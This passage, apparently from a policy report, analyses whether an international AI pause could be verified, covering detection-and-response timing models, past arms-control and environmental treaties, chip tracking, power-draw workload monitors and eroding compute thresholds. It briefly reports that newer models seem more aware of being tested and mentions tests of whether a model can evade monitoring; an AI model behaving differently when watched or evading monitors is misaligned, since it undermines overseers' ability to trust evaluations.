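Repeated inspections raise *d*. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and finds 80% of the faults in those it checks. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. Inspections this effective would deter the slow-takeoff cheat with a single visit. The chance of detection would pass 87% only after six annual visits, and in a fast takeoff the cheat would have finished long before the sixth. Real inspections would probably do worse, because a cheat who fools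 the inspectors once is likely to fool them again. Secret research may be especially hard to find, since it needs relatively few chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out.

### Catching a cheat in time

An agreement faces the same time limit as deterrence by sabotage. If *D* is the time others need to discover the violation, *R* the time they need to respond and *T* the breakout time, it can hold only if

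*D* + *R* < *T*

Verification proposals concentrate on *D*. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies methods for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, treats detection as the endpoint and does not specify the response. The response could easily take longer than detection. Under the draft halt treaty by Scher and colleagues, about a week could pass between a first query and an inspector's arrival. Sanctions might take months or years to change a government's mind.

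Detection time is partly luck, so it makes sense to combine the two conditions. Others have *T* − *R* months in which a discovery would still be useful. If monitoring turns up an active violation at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance of a discovery in time is 1 − exp(−*m*(*T* − *R*)). Cheating therefore does not pay if

*m* ≥ ln(1 + *B*/*S*) / (*T* − *R*)

If *B* is 1, *S* is 3 and there are 12 months to act, monitoring is enough even if it would take three and a half years on average to find a violation. If *B* is 20 and there are only three months, it has to find one in six weeks on average. That takes about 28 times as much monitoring, because the prize is larger and the window is shorter.

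In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a condition of this kind to examine how long a pause between two countries could last. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating after one year could therefore close the same gap in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years could close it in 5.7 months, even though the leader's visible lead would not have changed during the pause.

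The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example *B* is 0.7 and *S* is 1.5, so a 32% chance of detection is enough. The most monitoring both countries will accept gives that chance only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which it is for the first 18.9 months of the pause. Other assumptions move that date a good deal:

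| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The response takes two months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The shrinking window is a more robust result, but it depends on chips accumulating. In this model, an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window open. Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader temporarily is valuable in itself. In the example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting on schedule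 at month 36. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

The last row of the table is a problem for plans that want rivals to be evenly matched, such as AI 2040, because an even match makes the pause harder to keep in Gan's model. A follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement between them could start only if monitoring became much cheaper. Keeping one side well ahead makes cheating easier to respond to, but it also requires the other side to accept permanent inferiority.

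Gan's model suggests that protecting secrets could be at least as useful as controlling chips. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs to catch up, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. The model doesn't include the cost of either measure, and stopping ideas from spreading may be much harder than stopping shipments of chips.

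Deterring a rational government is also a low standard for a technology this dangerous. With a 32% chance of detection in time, a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

Extreme danger can even weaken an agreement. In Gan's model, if one country cheats, the other punishes it by restarting its own development. This threat is believable in the main example, but not when Gan substitutes the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than race, even if the follower cheats, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable,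 so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Roussel and colleagues find that greater danger makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, but they do not model secret cheating or the response to it. If alignment is very hard, a treaty needs a penalty other than resuming the race, such as cutting off chips or sabotaging the project, and that penalty has to work within the same few months.

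## The record of past treaties and international organisations

Mathematical models assume that governments weigh the chance of detection against the size of the penalty. Past treaties show what governments have done, though on matters that differ from AI in important ways. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the quantitative research on treaties of every kind. The researchers screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies of treaties between three or more countries. Only 82 gave enough detail to be pooled, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with one of the researchers.

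The studies measured different things, such as trade flows and rates of child labour. To compare them, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A treaty estimated to cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, would score 4, while one estimated to cut it by 20%, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, would score 1.3. The score therefore measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is.

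Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) suggests that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they break them.

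Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This counts against designs that rely on public reviews of compliance, such as the World Internet Conference's, and in favour of those that enforce compliance by withholding chips. Inspectors are still useful, because states can't punish violations that go undetected.

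Treaties negotiated by a few countries also did better than those negotiated by many, perhaps because large groups weaken the terms until everyone can accept them. This gives some support to starting with a small coalition. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports that the effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing and much smaller from ratification, and that there were none from entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that the negotiations themselves change behaviour. Another explanation is that governments sign once they have already decided to change.

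### What the averages leave out

That second explanation is selection, the main problem with nearly all research on treaties. Suppose 100 countries sign a treaty against nuclear weapons, and 90 of them never wanted any. If 92 never build a bomb, the treaty looks 92% effective, but it has stopped two countries at most. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argue that a treaty can attract countries that would have complied anyway and still constrain the others. This is surely right, but it doesn't show how many countries are in each group.

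Researchers have studied the effects of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) statistically more than those of most security treaties. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies, of which six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven had mixed or insignificant results. In the most careful one, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu matched members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a non-member. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the matching cannot be perfect, but the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

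The NPT may therefore have worked well even though security treaties as a group showed no measurable effect. Hoffman and colleagues had few studies of security treaties to pool, so they may have had too little data to detect an effect. Their synthesis is a good reason to doubt that signing an AI treaty would be enough, but it is not a basis for predicting how one particular treaty would do, and the individual precedents are more useful for that.

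### Nuclear inspections

Under the NPT, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Most countries joined anyway, and the treaty now has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

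CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. The IAEA carries out these inspections with modest resources. In a single year, its inspectors spent about 14,000 days at 1,400 facilities, an average of about ten days each, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Inspectors also helped to dismantle weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq and Libya between 1991 and 2004, according to SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute. South Africa, however, had already taken apart its seven devices in secret and declared them voluntarily.

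Before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material that a country had declared, one facility at a time, and did not look for undeclared sites. Iraq passed these checks while it built a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. Inspectors discovered the secret programme only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. The IAEA then took six years to introduce the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes that countries can still decline it. Chip registers have the same weakness, because inspectors stationed at declared data centres would learn little about an undeclared cluster. A treaty therefore also needs ways to find hidden clusters.

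In North Korea, the inspectors did find the problem quickly. The country joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). Inspections began the next month. The inspectors' measurements did not match North Korea's declaration, and North Korea refused them access to two waste sites that could have explained the difference (International Peace Institute, 2010). In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board declared it in breach on 1 April, and the Security Council voted "to invite" it to comply, according to the United Nations.

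A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, and North Korea left the NPT in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day, arguing that it had already served the rest in 1993 (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Chronology*). It tested a bomb in October 2006, thirteen and a half years after it was found in breach. Other governments had ample warning but never agreed on a response strong enough to stop it. The draft halt treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a departing member to surrender its large clusters first, but North Korea's example suggests that a determined government would refuse.

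Military force can disrupt inspections, as it did in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. A second war began in February 2026. By November, inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Before the strikes, it had counted about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran now knows where all of it is. Iranian members of parliament have since debated leaving the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

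An attack may delay a project, but it can also end the access that lets other countries see what remains of it. Deterrence by sabotage carries this risk, as does any treaty that permits air strikes as a last resort. The dispute over Iran has also affected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a whole. In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference failed for the third time in a row, this time mainly over Iran. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a modest agreement to strengthen the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

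### Intelsat and CERN

Intelsat is the best evidence that a joint project can start quickly. Congress committed the United States to a global satellite system in August 1962, before any talks with other countries. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. The first satellite flew in April 1965, and the system covered every continent by 1969.

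Forethought gives three reasons for the speed. The United States wanted a quick victory in the space race, it negotiated only with a small group of allies, and everyone put off the hardest questions. The interim agreements gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could not block such decisions indefinitely.

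In return, the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969 and took four years to produce a working system. The new system capped the American share at 40%, and the American company that had managed the satellites gradually lost that role. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, opened in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, until customers moved to domestic satellites, regional systems and undersea cables. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

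The renegotiation of Intelsat seems the least likely part of its history to carry over to AGI. All sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up influence that it would probably have lost anyway. If a project built AGI, its lead might grow, which would remove that reason to give up influence. Intelsat also never included military satellites, which armed forces built for themselves. A joint AGI project that excluded military AI would leave out some of the most dangerous systems.

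CERN took slightly longer to set up. The idea reached UNESCO, the United Nations body for science and culture, in 1950, and twelve European countries signed the convention in 1953. The laboratory has since found several fundamental particles, including the Higgs boson in 2012, and its members still share the cost. But it publishes its results and does no military work, and American laboratories competed with it for decades. CERN is good evidence that governments can fund expensive research together for seventy years. However, a joint AGI project would most need to keep secrets and stop a race, and CERN is no evidence that a joint laboratory can do either.

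### Ozone, chemical weapons and biological weapons

The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the most successful environmental treaty. Countries have phased out about 98% of these chemicals since 1987. A few companies made most of them and could develop substitutes. Members also banned trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and a fund paid for poorer countries to switch.

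AI treaties could directly copy the Montreal Protocol's rule that members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a vote that binds all of them, with no new round of ratification. The first version only required members to halve their use of the main chemicals, but by 1990 they had agreed to end that use altogether. A treaty limiting training compute would need to lower its limit about as fast to keep up with better algorithms. Governments might find this harder to accept for AI, which has no substitute and is worth far more than refrigerants.

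Detecting violations was slow even under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. A six-year delay was short enough to protect the ozone layer, but it would be far too long in a race to superintelligence. Outsiders also can't detect AI training by measuring the atmosphere.

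The conventions on chemical and biological weapons come close to a natural experiment on inspections, because only the chemical one has them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit both military sites and private chemical plants. By July 2023, members had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, though they finished 16 years after the original deadline. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Other countries suspected this but could not prove it, and Russia admitted it only in 1992. Negotiators worked for years on adding inspections to the convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

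Inspections may not explain all of the difference. Chemical weapons require large quantities of material, and armies had found them only moderately useful. Biological weapons can start from a small sample in an ordinary laboratory, which makes them harder to inspect and may be one reason their treaty has no inspectors. The chemical treaty has also failed at times. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons. The main penalty was that it lost its voting rights in the organisation. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and a true one would require a response. The draft halt treaty permits 20 inspections a year in any one country, and these might go unused for the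 same reason.

AI resembles both chemical and biological weapons. A large training run, like a chemical plant, is big and hard to hide. A finished model is more like a pathogen, since anyone who has one copy can make more. This favours placing inspectors at training sites, and it suggests that a treaty would have much less control over models that have already spread.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. No country would have a veto over punishments for violators. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. It abstained when a UN commission approved the plan that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

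Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which examine the failure of the Baruch Plan. One explanation is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other explanations include growing hostility between the two sides, excessive secrecy, fears about sovereignty, and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb, so it might have refused any plan. With only one case, nobody can tell which cause was decisive.

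The order of steps still looks like an avoidable mistake, because the weaker side had to open its territory and stop its programme while the stronger side kept its weapons and promised to give them up later. Under MacAskill's plan, China would similarly stop frontier training and rely on American promises about access and sovereignty. An agreement would have a better chance if both sides gave something up at the same time. The draft halt treaty does better on this point because the same limits would apply to the United States and China from the start.

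The plan also shows how quickly what is politically possible can change. Between 1944 and 1951, leading officials seriously discussed giving up national control of the most powerful weapon ever made, an idea that would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. A disaster involving AI might have a similar effect, but it could be much easier to explain away than the bombing of Hiroshima, which left no doubt about what the weapon could do.

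### How long agreements take

The table counts from the first formal step towards each agreement. Choosing that step takes some judgement, and a different choice could change a figure by several years.

| Agreement | First formal step | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, interim | August 1962 | August 1964 | August 1964 | 2 years |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years |
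| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3½ years |
| Intelsat, permanent | February 1969 | August 1971 | February 1973 | 4 years |
| CERN | June 1950 | July 1953 | September 1954 | 4 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5½ years |
| NPT | December 1961 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 8 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
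| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | Never | None |

If governments began in January 2027 and worked as fast as the founders of Intelsat, they would have an agreement in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. At the pace of the NPT, the agreement would take effect in 2035, and at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 2044. If AGI is ten years away, every pace in the table except the slowest would be fast enough.

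Only the Montreal Protocol went from talks to signature in under 14 months, and it followed a broader ozone convention that governments had been discussing since 1982 and signed in 1985. Counted from 1982, the protocol took seven years. Intelsat's approach looks easier to copy quickly, because its interim agreements took effect on signature and left the permanent terms for later. But Intelsat's founders were allies and did not have to inspect each other's military secrets.

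A treaty can also work poorly after it enters into force. Iraq deceived inspectors more than twenty years after the NPT was signed. An AI inspectorate would have much less time to learn from its mistakes, particularly in a fast takeoff.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Many critics in Hatz's review think AI differs too much from nuclear technology for an "IAEA for AI" to work. The most serious difference is that people can copy model weights, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium can be in only one place, and inspectors can weigh it. By 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes. This objection seems right, since nuclear safeguards offer little guidance on models that have already spread.

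The objection applies less to controls on training, as Belfield argues, though chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation. Algorithms can also leak. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work Hatz reviews, cites Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that even very strict security would leave rivals close behind. If so, a developer that postponed its safety work until just before it built powerful AI would have little time to do it.

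Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. This is a smaller obstacle than critics suggest, because inspectors already enter private chemical plants. But a government may have to acquire powers over its own companies before it can make commitments to other countries. The commercial value of AI is a bigger problem. Most countries gave up little income when they renounced nuclear weapons, but a halt to AI development would deprive some of the world's largest companies of much of their expected growth. The chemical weapons treaty avoided this kind of conflict by banning weapons while letting the chemical industry make nearly everything else. The same approach would work for AI only if inspectors could tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, which is difficult when the same model can write software and help design a better model.

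AI also changes faster than the institutions that would govern it. The IAEA took six years to respond to Iraq, and over a similar period AI went from chatbots few people had heard of to agents that do part of a laboratory's research.

Hatz replies that most of the works reviewed don't depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear technology. Nuclear history can provide concepts such as deterrence, show what to avoid, and make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. Many researchers who do borrow from institutions recommend hybrids that take separate functions from several bodies. A hybrid for AI might combine Intelsat's interim agreements, the Montreal Protocol's adjustable limits and trade rules, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections of private industry.

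This convincingly answers the objection that nobody can copy the IAEA, but it is weaker evidence that a hybrid would work, because each function succeeded as part of a larger bargain. The Montreal Protocol's limits were easy to tighten because companies had found substitutes, and its threat to ban trade with non-members was believable because members did not need non-members' products. A hybrid with the same rules but without those conditions might do no better than the average treaty in Hoffman and colleagues' synthesis.

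Designers also cannot copy the political conditions that made a past treaty possible. Boudreaux, another researcher in Hatz's review, argues that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI. If they came to believe that neither could control a superintelligence, they would share an interest in restraint, much as the two nuclear superpowers did. If each still thinks it could win the race safely, the closer precedent is 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic energy.

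## Whether an agreement on AI can be checked

To avoid the mistake that nuclear inspectors made in Iraq, AI inspectors would have to check that known chips do only what their owners have declared and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government bent on cheating would exploit whichever check was weaker. The paper concludes that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of chips for months, but that most of the technical methods still need a lot of work.

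| What inspectors check | What it can show | What it can miss | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many advanced chips exist and who bought them | Chips sold before tracking began | Customers and order sizes | Feasible now, if suppliers cooperate |
| Location and power use | Large data centres | Sites much smaller than 10,000 H100 chips | Few from satellites, more from electricity records | In use for large sites |
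| What the chips are running | Whether the work matches the declaration | Small amounts of undeclared work | Model weights, data and code | Sensors tested on single chips, most other methods only designed |
| Finished models | What a model can do | Models that nobody shows the inspectors | Few with ordinary access, many with deep access | In use, mostly by agreement with companies |
| Reports from staff | Anything the staff know | Projects with a few loyal staff | Potentially anything | Available now, but of unknown effectiveness |

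### Counting chips and finding data centres

New chips are the easiest thing to count. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, so inspectors at its factories could track nearly every new one to a declared data centre.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, 1% of them in one place could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Watching only the best-known developers would not be enough, because they probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

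These records would reveal some commercial secrets but few military ones. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A list of data centres is also much less useful to a rival than the models inside them.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government is trying to hide it.

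Outsiders can sometimes estimate a data centre's computing capacity as well as locate it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Electricity records would help inspectors find data centres if power companies handed them over, but inspectors would have far more sites to check if they included small ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The IAEA inspects about 1,400 nuclear facilities a year. An agency of that size could visit all the large data centres each year, but it would have to be 7 to 21 times bigger to visit the small ones as well.

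### Seeing what the chips are doing

So far, researchers who test ways to tell permitted AI work from forbidden work on real hardware have mainly measured electricity.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of the chip while it was idle or running a finished AI model, then used it to build a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even though Kimpson disguised some of it in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

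That result is encouraging, but the test used one chip and a very small model, whereas frontier models train on thousands of chips. Nobody in the test adapted the disguises to beat the monitor. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 chips watched separately would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would also have to supervise the original recordings, because a falsified one could make the monitor useless without anyone noticing.

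Two other studies in 2026 trained software to recognise AI training directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reached 97% accuracy on families of models the software had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using readings from nine types of chip. Kimpson reports that detection fell against some disguises the software had not learned, in one case to 43%. Detection also fell in Gargiulo and Kulp's study, but a second test recovered most of the loss.

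Measuring how much computation a chip has done is harder. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested Nvidia A100 chips and found that power readings alone set only a loose limit on undeclared computation. The energy needed for one operation varies, so the same reading is consistent with very different amounts of computation. Inspectors could set a much tighter limit if they could re-run the declared work for comparison.

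To re-run that work, they would need the developer's model, data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The developer's files would go in, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. Both sides would have to trust the cluster's hardware, and Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an open problem.

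Most of the remaining methods exist only as designs. Chips could keep signed records of their work. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary security features, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. Separate devices could copy the data that passes between chips, though the strongest versions would need new hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware methods for feasibility and finds that the methods most important for a treaty, such as metering built into chips and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature.

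Governments could make up for some of this with physical access. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that on-site inspection can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Inspectors can also simply confirm that a chip is switched off. A very strict treaty could therefore be easier to verify at known sites than a moderate one, but it would also give governments more reason to hide chips elsewhere.

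### Testing models and asking staff

Tests of finished models are already common, and they measure what matters for a treaty more directly than a count of chips. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. But testers can't assess a model that its developer keeps hidden. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also cautions that newer models are more aware of being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

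Staff may know about hidden models and could reveal them through whistleblower programmes or interviews. Baker and colleagues consider these the readiest methods because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Automation could weaken these methods, because a secret project needs fewer people, any of whom might report it, if AI agents do most of a laboratory's work.

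Outside evaluators can also work inside a company. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the pace of research.

The evaluation group METR had deep access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. Anthropic had agreed to this review, and the reviewers were not working for a rival government. If Chinese inspectors reviewed an American company, or American inspectors a Chinese one, the company would probably want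 to hide more, and the inspectors' government would be less willing to accept a conclusion without the evidence.

### How AI progress erodes compute limits

Even perfect monitoring of large training runs would become less useful as developers learned to do more with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take this many after *t* years:

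*C* = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

The number of chips falls at the same rate. The figures in the table are for a 100-day training run on chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed Scher and colleagues use for an H100 in their draft moratorium.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for 100 days | How visible the site would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,600 | Satellites would probably find it |
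| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ | 1,900 | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ | 320 | Harder still |
| 2.6 | 10²⁴ | 120 | Little bigger than a shipping container |

Within about two and a half years, a run that now needs a conspicuous data centre would fall below the draft moratorium's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the slower, threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite, this would take 4.2 years. Newer chips would make the site even smaller, because each one does more work than an H100.

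Some proposed compute thresholds already look too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of the models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier. Belfield's proposed threshold for notifying governments is 10²⁶, so it would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Two of the treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares ban only training runs above 10²⁷.

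*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) called the disclosure really bad news for most agreements that rely on verifying computation. A reply pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, a limit at that level would cover the largest models but miss others nearly as capable.

Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have more models to inspect. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028.

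The number of operations used to train a model has also become a worse guide to what it can do. Epoch AI explains that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, initial training on large amounts of data accounted for 90–99% of the computation. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training and from having one model learn from another's output, and regulators often don't count the computation these methods use.

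OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that companies base common limits partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan objects that later training can improve a model a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

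Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors stationed on site. These measure danger better than counting chips does, but they require far more access. Companies in one country might accept that access, but rival governments would find it much harder to accept.

### Would a halt slow efficiency research too?

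The sixfold estimate comes from a period when companies could run as many experiments as they could afford, which a halt would prevent. Researchers usually have to train models to test a new method, and *My picture of the present in AI* counts computing power for experiments among the inputs to better algorithms. If a halt cut the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations would take 6.6 years instead of 2.6.

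If the leading AI developers halted, those who ignored the halt would probably slow down too, because they would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They save time by adopting efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved and by training on the output of American models.

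Inspectors would struggle to tell whether efficiency research had stopped, because much of it needs few chips and the result may be a few lines of code. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR found that much of the redacted evidence about the pace of research had several plausible interpretations. AI may also do more of this work itself, and Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects that this could speed up progress even if training runs do not get much bigger.

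A halt would probably slow efficiency gains but not stop them, because it would end the largest experiments and leave many small ones. Nobody has measured how large the slowdown would be, so governments should not expect a limit on computation to stay effective for decades.

### How much checking each design needs

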